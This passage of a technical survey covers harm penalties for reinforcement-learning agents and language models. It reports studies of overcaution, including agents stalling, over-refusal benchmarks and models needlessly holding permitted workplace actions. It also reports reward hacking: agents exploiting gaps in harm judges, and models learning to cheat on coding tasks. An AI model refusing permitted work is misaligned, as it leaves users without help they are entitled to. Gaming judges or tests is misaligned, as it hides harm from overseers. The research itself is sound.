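Harm by omission is even harder to detect. In a scene that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate their benchmark, the agent can help a victim, leave without helping, steal from the victim or destroy evidence, and the game rewards none of these. A prior may flag the theft from the command alone. But if the agent abandons the victim by walking away, the prior's only input is "I go north." Longer descriptions don't necessarily solve this. Al Nahian and colleagues' classifier was given full sentences written by people who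 knew the setting, and it still rated avoiding the team meeting as more acceptable than joining it.

A prior that takes only the command as input gives that command the same score in every situation. If the command is harmful in a fraction p of the situations where it comes up, always flagging it is wrong in 1 − p of them, and never flagging it is wrong in p. The error rate for that command is therefore at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, no matter how well the prior is trained. For example, if "take lamp" is theft in three scenes out of ten, any threshold either passes all three thefts or penalises the seven harmless acts.

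The Jiminy Cricket labels probably understate this problem because they don't account for possible justifications. Breaking into a house is labeled bad regardless of what happened earlier, so a prior can match the label without information about earlier events. The labels still depend partly on the scene, because the annotators attached them to the places in the source code where specific events occur.

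Adding the scene to the prior's input is the natural remedy, but the evidence that this works in these games is indirect. GALAD, whose prior took the last two game descriptions as input along with the action, did less harm than policy shaping with bare commands, but other differences between the two agents could explain that. Length is also a practical limit, because Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained a smaller version of Delphi for policy shaping on inputs of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and two game descriptions can easily be longer.

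Irrelevant details in the context can also change the score. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* includes ten sets of three scenarios, and the scenarios within each set differ only in the demographics of the people described. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets when it answered immediately and in one when it reasoned first. For GPT-5.5, the numbers were two and one.

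A designer can test for both problems with pairs of scenes. In the first kind of pair, the scenes differ only in a morally relevant fact, such as whether the owner has agreed to lend the lamp, and their scores should differ. In the second kind, the scenes differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the owner's name, and their scores should be nearly the same. If the scores are the same within every pair of the first kind, the added text is not improving the prior.

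### Disputed labels

Some apparent errors are disagreements between people. Ammanabrolu and colleagues randomly chose 210 scenes that the Jiminy Cricket annotators had marked as morally significant. Five crowd workers read each scene with the 15 turns before it and judged whether the agent's conduct was morally significant, whether it was good or bad, whom it affected and how serious it was.

| Judgement | Agreement with the games' labels | Agreement between pairs of workers | Krippendorff's alpha |
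|---|---|---|---|
| Morally significant | 81% | 73% | Not given |
| Good or bad | 67% | 83% | 0.30 |
| Good or bad, and for whom | 50% | 70% | 0.30 |
| All of these, and how serious | 24% | 35% | 0.17 |

The 83% agreement between workers looks high beside an alpha of 0.30. Alpha compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

With Dₒ = 0.17 and α = 0.30, Dₑ is about 0.24, so workers would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is high partly because workers could give several answers, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted any overlap as agreement. (The calculation assumes that they applied this rule to alpha too.)

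Hendrycks and colleagues report far higher agreement for the same labelling scheme. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes from three games. They agreed on the broad category (good or bad, and for whom) in every scene, and on the full label in 40 scenes (95%).

The two checks measure different things. The benchmark's annotators were students selected for the work, who matched each scene to a list of standard examples and ignored anything that might justify the act. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the same list in the same way. The crowd workers saw the same examples but were told to use their own judgement and that no answer was right or wrong. They also knew what had led up to the act. Their 67% shows how often people who know the circumstances agree with the benchmark's labels. If that figure is a share of all 210 scenes, more than half of the disagreement comes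 from scenes that the workers did not consider morally significant.

Disputed labels affect both the agent, when the prior learns from them, and the evaluation, when researchers use them to count harm. A prior that matched the crowd workers perfectly would still get many of these scenes wrong by the games' labels, so part of the gap between the learned prior and the oracle may consist of cases where ordinary people would agree with the prior's label. Severity, the most disputed part of the label, makes little difference to Ammanabrolu and colleagues' comparison of agents, because counting it changed none of the trends they discuss.

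*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) groups Delphi with ETHICS as work that reduces moral judgement to predicting a label for a short text. Critics, including Talat and colleagues (2022), make the more basic objection that this approach is a category error. They argue that a single label hides the differences between people's values and does not account for how a new fact can overturn a verdict.

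Three of Delphi's creators, Liwei Jiang, Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi, also co-wrote the GALAD paper. The paper uses Delphi to nudge an agent's choices within a game, not to settle moral questions on its own. It acknowledges that the training data and the games lean heavily towards Western norms, and warns against using such agents to judge what people do in real life. These limits answer the worry about treating Delphi as a moral authority. The objection about differing values still applies, because subtracting λh penalises the agent according to one set of verdicts even where people disagree.

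A designer could keep some of that disagreement by using the share of raters who call an act harmful as the label. An act that three of five raters condemn would then have h = 0.6, and with λ = 5 the penalty would be 3 points instead of 5. Thresholding the score would remove this difference. ETHICS excludes commonsense scenarios on which raters disagreed, so it can't provide such labels for them. The shares also wouldn't represent everyone. Of the 71 workers who checked the GALAD scenes, 70% were white and 66% identified as liberal or moderately liberal. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) describes the accuracy of language models' moral judgements across cultures as relatively understudied, so a designer who needs a prior for another country should collect ratings there.

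### Order and instructions

A language-model judge can also change its verdict when the designer rearranges the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 100 of their dilemmas without changing their text. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, changed 22.5%. Both effects are about three times as large as that of small edits. Models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test.

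These rates overstate the difficulty for a harm prior with a yes-or-no output. There were five possible verdicts, so some changes only extended the blame from one person to two. Across all the edits to the dilemmas' text, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes reversed whether the narrator was at fault. This means that about 7% of all verdicts changed in a way that matters for a penalty.

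*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The researchers asked three small open models to reason within one school of ethics and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons between answers. Each scenario gave only three comparisons, and 78% would correspond to seven contradictions in nine comparisons. The questions also posed slightly different moral conflicts, so some of the different answers may have been reasonable.

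Training can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave Google's small Gemma-4 4B model 680 ambiguous moral choices. Reversing the order of the two options changed 14.3% of its verdicts. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning to argue well, with the model itself as the judge, and the rate fell to 6.6%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. Putting four worked examples in the prompt reduced the rate of changed verdicts further, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, compared with 5.2% originally.

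A low rate of changed verdicts is therefore not enough to qualify a judge as a harm prior. The designer also needs to count the judge's mistakes on labelled actions, and should choose the prompt before setting the threshold τ. If the prompt changes later, the designer needs to set τ again, even if the definition of harm stays the same.

### Abstaining and combining priors

A designer can have a judge compare each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change with the order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. A model with 4 billion parameters failed to choose a consistent winner in 33.5% of pairs and agreed with the human ratings on 78.5% of the rest. When a verdict changes with the order, one of the two answers must be wrong, so a judge asked only once is right half the time on such pairs. Ignoring ties, asking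 once would therefore give an accuracy of about 70%. Abstaining on the inconsistent pairs raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points but leaves a third of pairs undecided. For a model with 31 billion parameters, it raises accuracy from about 77% to 80.4% and leaves only 10.7% of pairs undecided. The test concerned the quality of arguments, so the gain for harm scores could be different.

For a judge that rates one action at a time, the designer can repeat the question and measure how much the answers vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use normalised entropy:

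NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k. The measure is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. With five possible verdicts, a split of ten answers to five gives 0.40. At an entropy of 0.40, the paper's statistical model predicts that an edit to the dilemma will change the verdict 35% to 55% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% at 0.05. The correlation between entropy and changed verdicts is moderate, from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model (the abstract gives higher values, from 0.37 to 0.71). Entropy can identify cases where the judge is inconsistent, but not those where it gives the same wrong answer every time. Collecting 15 answers per action also multiplies the computation needed for scoring by 15.

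When the harm prior can't classify an action as harmful or harmless, the agent still has to decide whether to take it. With no penalty on such actions, the agent is free to take the harmful ones, and with the full penalty it avoids them all. A reduced penalty is a compromise, and for rare but serious acts a designer can have the agent ask a person.

Combining several priors can reduce errors that a single prior repeats. Suppose each of three priors catches 40% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, their errors are independent, and 3 of every 100 actions are harmful. If an action is flagged only when at least two priors flag it, the share of all actions misclassified falls from 11.5% to about 4.7%. Wrong flags fall from 10% to 2.8% of harmless actions, but the share of harmful actions caught also falls, from 40% to about 35%.

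| Rule for flagging an action | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior alone | 40% | 10% | 11% |
| Any of the three flags it | 78% | 27% | 8% |
| At least two flag it | 35% | 2.8% | 28% |
| All three flag it | 6% | 0.1% | 66% |

Requiring two flags removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms and loses only about an eighth of the detections. Real priors will do less well because their errors overlap. RoBERTa and Delphi, for example, were both trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Cases that are difficult for one model also tend to be difficult for the others. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, when one reasoning model re-examined its verdict on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time.

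Models disagree often enough for a second opinion to be informative. In the same study, pairs of models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of dilemmas on average. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) also found high disagreement between judges rating the same output. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice, so a second prior may be most useful for subtler harms.

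None of these studies trained an agent on combined scores, so whether combining them improves an agent's conduct is untested. Before training, a designer can use labelled actions to measure how often two priors miss the same harmful action. If each prior misses 60% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 36%. If the measured figure is close to 60%, the second prior misses almost the same actions as the first, so it adds computation but catches few additional harmful actions.

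## When the penalty makes the agent too cautious

A harm penalty can make an agent avoid harmless actions as well as harmful ones. This has three common causes, and each needs a different fix. The prior may flag an action that the task requires, the penalty weight may be so large that doing nothing yields the highest total reward, or the penalty may start before the agent has learned what the task rewards. The agent behaves much the same way in all three cases, waiting or walking back and forth between two rooms.

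### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for delivering medicine to a house behind a rusty gate. It has to force the gate, which harms nobody, and all its other actions have a harm score of 0. If the prior wrongly scores forcing the gate at 0.8, the delivery is worth 10 − 0.8λ, and the agent gives up once λ exceeds 12.5. If the oracle replaced the prior, the score would be 0 and the agent would deliver the medicine at any λ. It is better to correct the score, for example by rewording the command or adding the scene to the prior's input, than to lower λ, which would get the agent through the gate but also weaken the penalty for real harms.

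Now suppose the noise of the gate wakes a neighbour, and 0.1 is the right score. At λ = 200 the delivery is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent does nothing. It would also do nothing with the oracle's score, which would be the same. The weight is too high, and any λ below 100 would fix it. A harm budget that no working policy can meet has the same effect, because it drives λ up without limit. Sometimes no weight works, as in the two-path example with noisy scores, and the designer has to correct the scores first.

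Even with a perfect prior and a suitable weight, an agent may be too cautious because the penalty started too early. To test this, the designer can train an agent without the penalty until it completes the task, then add the penalty at full weight. If the agent keeps completing the task, the weight was suitable but the penalty originally started too early. If it stops, the problem is the scores or the weight.

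| Cause | Typical signs in the training logs | With the oracle instead of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| False positive on a necessary action | The agent gets to the same place in most episodes, then waits or repeats harmless commands; one or two commands account for most of the penalty | Completion recovers |
| Weight too large | Completion rises, then falls as the penalty lowers the value of earlier actions; completed episodes have a negative total reward | Completion stays low if the task involves some real harm |
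| Penalty too early | Completion never rises above that of random play, and the agent soon tries fewer kinds of action | Completion stays low if untrained agents do real harm |

Measured harm falls in all three cases, so a designer who watches only the harm score may mistake a stalled agent for a successful one. With policy shaping, if the Q-values come from the task reward alone, the designer can also spot the problem in the logs, where the agent repeatedly passes over the flagged command even though its Q-value stays high.

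Agents in the Jiminy Cricket games completed almost the same amount whether policy shaping used the learned prior or the oracle, so the prior's false positives do not seem to have limited their progress on average.

### Penalties without a task reward

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) concerns language-model agents that make phone calls and handle support tickets for people. Such an agent can't practise on millions of real calls, and its task reward doesn't reflect whether it rang someone outside business hours. Li and Shi therefore subtract λ from the reward when a fixed rule detects a forbidden action, and add β when the agent does something the rules require. They tested this on stand-ins such as simulated customer service, command-line work and theorem proving.

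Li and Shi train the agent with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts all fail, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 violations, and λ = 1. Their rewards differ only because of the penalties, and are 0, −1, −2 and −3. Relative to the group's average of −1.5, the attempts score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the agent did nothing in the attempt without violations, training makes doing nothing more likely. They call this the inaction trap.

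The clearest demonstration comes from Li and Shi, who trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They tested five training signals, with three runs each. With a penalty for failed proof steps and no task reward, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. With the three signals that had no penalty, the model kept working in every run. With a penalty and a credit for progress, the model collapsed in two runs and reached perfect success in the third. Li and Shi consider the exact figures noisy and rely only on the pattern. The test is also harsher than most harm penalties, because few people find a proof without some failed steps, whereas many tasks can be done without causing harm.

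They recommend four rules for designing a penalty:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies. An agent that loses points for overwriting a file it hasn't read should gain points for reading the file first.
- Make sure the agent tries the compliant action early in training, with a few demonstrations if necessary, and choose targets it can't game.

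The evidence that the credit helps is mixed. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, only the full recipe consistently achieved high success with almost no violations over five runs. In theorem proving, the credit rescued only one run in three.

A designer can check whether an agent is becoming passive by counting its productive actions. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a real command line, the penalty cut a small model's violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. But the model rarely solved a task with the penalty (9.7%) or without it (12.2%), so this is weak evidence about how much a penalty reduces a capable agent's performance.

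A badly chosen rule can still keep the agent from doing its task. In simulated airline customer service, a general rule to confirm before making a risky call led the agent to stop making such calls within a few rounds of training. Rules tied to the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect.

Li and Shi also warn against learned judges. In another customer-service test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters acted as its own judge. It caught every violation and 94% of its flags were correct, which is far more accurate than a harm prior is likely to be in a text game. Models trained on its penalties never completed the task, while those trained on the fixed rule had an average success rate of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the judge's false alarms. However, one complete success and two complete failures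 would produce the same average and standard deviation as the fixed rule's, so the difference may be due to a single run.

### Moving the danger threshold

Sanchez and Sahin penalised their agent whenever a classifier's danger score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.25 to 0.95. The agent walks along a simulated pavement towards a goal, and stepping into the street ends the episode with no penalty from the environment. The classifier was trained before the agent started training, on 38 short sequences that approach the danger and 38 that don't, so it is closer to a harm prior than the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, which learned from the agent's own catastrophes. The averages below cover five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

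| Agent | Steps per episode | Penalty per episode | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 115 | 0 | Never found the goal |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 0.082 |
| Earlier method, scoring single images | 61 | 29.6 | 0.028 |

At the 0.25 setting, anything that resembled an approach to the street brought a penalty. In one run the agent moved to a penalty-free place and avoided every sign of danger. At 0.60 it survived longest but found the goal only once, for a few episodes. At 0.95 only close matches counted, so the agent explored more, found the goal most often and died sooner. Sanchez and Sahin compare the 0.25 setting to an anxiety disorder. They also say it produced the longest episodes, although by their own averages episodes were longer at 0.60.

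The agents did not solve the task at any threshold. Their average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier agent that had a good policy to follow. The threshold mostly changed how the agents failed, and long episodes here indicate caution rather than success. Sanchez and Sahin attribute some of the failures to the training algorithm's poor exploration, so an agent that explores better might respond differently to the threshold.

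The earlier method penalised every step, by nearly 0.5 on average. The agent could not avoid the penalty by waiting, so it did best to end the episode quickly, in this case by walking into the street. A harm prior that scores even "wait" above zero creates the same incentive in any task the agent can end. Unusually short episodes can also be a sign of too much penalty.

### Over-refusal in language models

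A chatbot over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request. An early test for this, XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection of prompts that only sound dangerous, including a hard subset that several models of the time refused.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and found that the classic over-refusal tests leave little room for improvement. Jordan counted refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's classifier, a filter outside the model. Retraining the model would not stop the classifier from blocking prompts. Anthropic reports that the over-refusal rate of its Claude Opus 5 is among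 the lowest of any recent model, but a classifier can still block users' prompts.

Refusal rates vary greatly with the subject. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology questions, though there were only twelve, each asked five times. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate an environment in text. Four Claude models refused 41% to 80% of its items, nearly always because a filter classed them as cyber content, while the other 16 models had no such refusals.

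How a choice is presented can also affect whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had models choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

Agents with tools can refuse work that they have permission to do. Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, gave language models 106 workplace decisions, with the evidence for each, and asked whether to proceed or hold. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held. In one pair of cases, all 30 combinations held back 12,400 debt notices that a legal review had found unlawful, but 24 also held back a single notice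 that had passed its checks on legal authority, eligibility and due process.

The rate of needless holds ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, both without reasoning. More reasoning lowered nano's rate to 44.6% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 14.3% to 30.4%. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three raters, the overall rate rose to 41.1%, so the imbalance doesn't depend on their labels. The imbalance may partly reflect harder questions, because they did not match the two groups of cases for difficulty. The models only read about the actions and did not carry them out.

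### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training rewards a model for refusing requests that look harmful and answering the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this failed in OpenAI's o3. When a request read like an engineering problem, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound, but it refused a second request for the same information that sounded more malicious.

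OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer. The model first learns from examples in which it consults a safety policy and then answers fully, gives only general guidance, or declines and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = u × s

where u is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count towards u even if the model declines the request. Suppose a bare refusal has u = 0.1 and s = 1, general guidance has u = 0.6 and s = 1, and a complete but dangerous answer has u = 1 and s = 0. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the model learns to give the guidance.

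Because the product can't fall below zero, small false alarms don't make refusal the best choice. If the safety model wrongly gives the guidance s = 0.7, the reward is 0.42, well above the 0.1 for refusal. With a subtracted penalty, u − λ(1 − s), and λ = 5, the guidance would earn 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, less than refusal. Multiplication worked badly in text games partly because most steps earn nothing, but here every answer receives its own reward. However, a false alarm with s = 0 still makes refusal better, and a slightly unsafe answer with u = 1 and s = 0.7 earns more than the safe guidance.

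Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers safer for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same for other requests. Helpfulness, measured only on safe answers, rose slightly for harmless requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The second gain is large partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest score, while an answer that offers useful alternatives gets a 3. These results are better evidence that the method makes refusals more useful than that it fixes over-refusal.

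Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained one. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 requests related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the two models were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, and found larger gains in safety, but those models differ in many other ways.

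All these results come from OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims for more constructive answers but does not test OpenAI's method. It keeps the refusal and steers the model towards adding an explanation and alternatives.

### When caution is worth its price

Preventing some harms is worth losing a good deal of work. Suppose an action earns 4 points but has a 1% chance of destroying a database worth 1,000. The action loses 6 points on average, so the agent should hold back, even though the action would be harmless 99 times out of 100. A person can usually approve the action later, but the database may be impossible to restore. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Because the model is more capable at cyber tasks, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses.

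Holding back can also do irreversible harm, for instance when urgent medicine arrives late. Too much caution may also drive users to other systems. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, a security consultant suggests that overcautious safeguards are encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. A penalty can also reduce the work an agent does without preventing any harm, as in Clerk World, where at least some of the lost reward led to no extra help.

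To see what caution costs, a designer can train agents at several weights and plot harm against completion. The harm should come from human or environment labels, because the prior's own scores would count false alarms as harm. An agent that is switched off belongs on the plot too, at zero for both. Suppose the results are:

| λ | Completion | Harm per episode | Completion points lost per unit of harm avoided, compared with the row above |
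|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | – |
| 1 | 78% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0 | 150 |
| Switched off | 0% | 0 | 40 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses little completion for the harm it prevents. Raising it from 3 to 10 loses 150 points of completion per unit of harm prevented. No designer should accept that trade, because running the λ = 3 agent in five episodes out of six and switching it off in the sixth also brings harm down to 1.0, with 58% completion instead of 40%. If preventing a unit of harm is worth more than about 58 points of completion (70/1.2), leaving the agent switched off is better still. A weight of 10 is therefore too cautious whatever value the designer places on preventing harm. The λε bound can limit the lost reward in advance, but it can't be used to identify a wasteful weight like this one. The same calculation can compare methods, such as a penalty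 during training and steering afterwards.

Irreversible harms need a separate plot or a larger weight in the total. Serdar and Mertayak count an error as 1, 2 or 4 depending on how hard the action is to reverse. Those weights are a judgement, and someone who thinks a lost database is a thousand times worse than a misfiled draft would choose others. They also propose counting new training as an improvement only if it reduces needless holds or unstable answers without letting more unsafe actions through. By a similar standard, Claude Sonnet 5 is not a clear improvement on Sonnet 4.6 for cyber-related coding. According to Anthropic, the newer model refuses malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refuses more harmless ones.

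## When the agent scores well on the harm prior and still does harm

A harm prior can catch nearly all the harmful actions in a test and still miss most of the harm a trained agent does. The test uses a fixed list of actions, but training moves the agent towards the actions with the highest reward after the penalty. Harmful actions that the prior scores as harmless keep their full reward, so training can favor them.

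### From rare misses to common behaviour

Suppose a game has 20 harmful shortcuts worth 10 points each and a harmless route worth 4. The prior gives a shortcut a harm score of 1 if it detects the harm and 0 if it doesn't, and λ = 10. A detected shortcut is then worth 0 and a missed one is worth 10. If the prior misses each shortcut independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one is unpenalised is

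1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

An agent that explores enough to find a shortcut the prior misses will then take it in every episode. The prior still detects 90% of the shortcuts on average, but it detects none of the harm the agent does. The miss rate would have to fall to about 0.26% to reduce the chance that the prior misses at least one shortcut to 5%.

Misses are often correlated, because similar actions can mislead the prior in the same way. The average number of missed shortcuts is two in every row of this table:

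| How the misses are related | Chance that the prior misses at least one | Average number missed when there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 88% | 2.3 |
| Five groups of four, each missed or detected together | 41% | 4.9 |
| All 20 missed or detected together | 10% | 20 |

When the prior's misses are correlated, a gap is less likely but larger. A designer can find a large gap by testing any one of the shortcuts in it, whereas finding independent misses requires testing every shortcut.

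The agent also has to try a shortcut that the prior misses before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied language models trained on a language-model judge's verdicts with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. The loophole that a model exploited first depended on how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. For example, a shortcut that an agent tries in 2% of episodes and the prior misses half the time goes unpenalised in 1% of episodes, ten times as often as one that the agent tries in 0.1% of episodes and the prior always misses. A measure combining the two rates gave the top rank to the loophole that was exploited first in all 12 main runs with an exploit, while the judge's error rate alone did so in six. A loophole that the judge accepts more often can still take over later.

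All the exploits occurred on hard prompts, where GRPO gives each success more influence. If one attempt in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt's normalised reward is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If four attempts earn 1, each gets a normalised reward of 1. A harm prior is therefore probably most vulnerable to exploits on tasks that the agent rarely completes without doing harm.

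### Gaming the task reward and gaming the prior

An agent games the task reward when it earns points in a way the designer didn't want, such as threatening the watchman to get into the safe. The harm penalty is meant to curb this, but it also gives the agent a reason to game the prior, which means avoiding the penalty by choosing harm that the prior underrates.

Suppose the threat earns 10 points with a harm score of 0.9, stealing the key earns 8 with a score of 0.3, and asking earns 4 with a score of 0.1. Without a penalty, the agent makes the threat. With λ = 10, the three options are worth 1, 5 and 3, so it steals the key. Its harm score has fallen by two-thirds, but it still harms the watchman.

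A designer needs human labels to tell whether the penalty is too weak or the harm prior is missing harmful acts. If the acts that people label harmful have high harm scores, the penalty is too weak, and if they have low scores, the prior has missed them. The designer also needs an agent trained without the penalty for comparison. If the penalised agent commits the missed acts more often than the unpenalised one, the penalty has probably pushed it towards them. Raising the penalty weight λ can deter acts with high scores, but it does nothing about harmful acts that score no higher than the harmless alternative.

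Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, deliberately left a gap in a penalty. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a penalty for complying with plainly worded harmful requests and a reward for helpful answers to the same requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 training steps, the share of seriously harmful answers to new rewritten requests had risen from 8% to 82%. It barely rose for plain requests, so the penalty gave almost no protection beyond the kind of request it covered. The setup exaggerates the problem, because half of each training batch consisted of rewritten prompts, while the gaps in a real prior would usually be smaller and less regular.

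The researchers also trained models that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against helping with serious harm. After 60 steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, fewer than the ordinary model, but they caught up with it by step 120. Rewarding them for following the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers further, but the rate still reached 65%. The delay was about as long without the rule against harm, so that rule was not its specific cause.

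In another experiment, the models trained on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The ordinary model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and models with the rules also learned to cheat. Mixing in conversational questions that rewarded them for following the rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations, did not reduce the cheating. This suggests that a harm penalty probably has to cover the situations in which the harm can occur.

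### Reward-model over-optimisation

The standard measurement of how a learned score diverges from true quality comes from research on reward models, which predict people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, because human judgements throughout training would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, those scores kept rising, but true quality, as measured by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

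They describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. When a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, true quality is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and when the model learns by reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain is lost. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the formula for sampling, true quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 it is back to its starting value.

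Part of the gap arises because selecting for a better score also selects for favorable errors in it. If the errors in a score vary as much as the true quantity, and both follow normal distributions, only half of any improvement in the score is real on average. An agent that lowers its harm score by 0.4 would lower its true harm by an average of 0.2. Noise of this kind can't make true quality fall, so the later decline must have another cause, such as larger errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

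Larger reward models and more training data improved true quality. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between learned and true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in training without a separate reward model.

### Measurements with harm judges

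In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement for harm scores. They trained two small language models with GRPO, using Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability p that an answer is harmful. The reward for an answer to a harmful request was 1 − p. Two other judges, whose scores were not used in the reward, measured the remaining harm.

Before training, the researchers tested Jev on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Jev put the probability of harm at 7% or less for 30 of them (11%). The researchers call these confident misses.

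Confident misses can become rarer while making up more of the harm that remains. Suppose a model goes from 100 harmful answers, including 10 confident misses, to 20, including 6. The number of confident misses has fallen by 40%, but their share of the harmful answers has tripled from 10% to 30%. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in most of their 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward. Confident misses fell in every run, significantly in seven, and in the main run they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. Their share of the remaining harm rose in 37 of 44 comparisons. Training reduced the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, but the misses did not become common.

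Other rewards had different results. The table shows the two runs of each version with Llama-3.1-8B and their scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests. Lower scores are better on both.

| Reward | Confidently missed harm | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.287 | 0.018 |
| Jev's probability | Fell | 0.040, 0.153 | 0.009, 0.013 |
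| Jev's verdict as yes or no | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points | 0.163, 0.167 | 0.021, 0.022 |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open judge | Flat by one measuring judge, higher by the other | 0.040, 0.063 | 0.046, 0.031 |

A designer who looked only at HarmBench would accept all three rewards. The yes-or-no version gives an answer with p = 0.49 the same reward as one with p = 0.01, so a model gains nothing by making a passing answer safer. It also gave identical rewards to every answer in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward used the probability itself. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups. Ignoring small differences helped in the Jiminy Cricket games, but it can also leave harm just below the threshold unpenalized.

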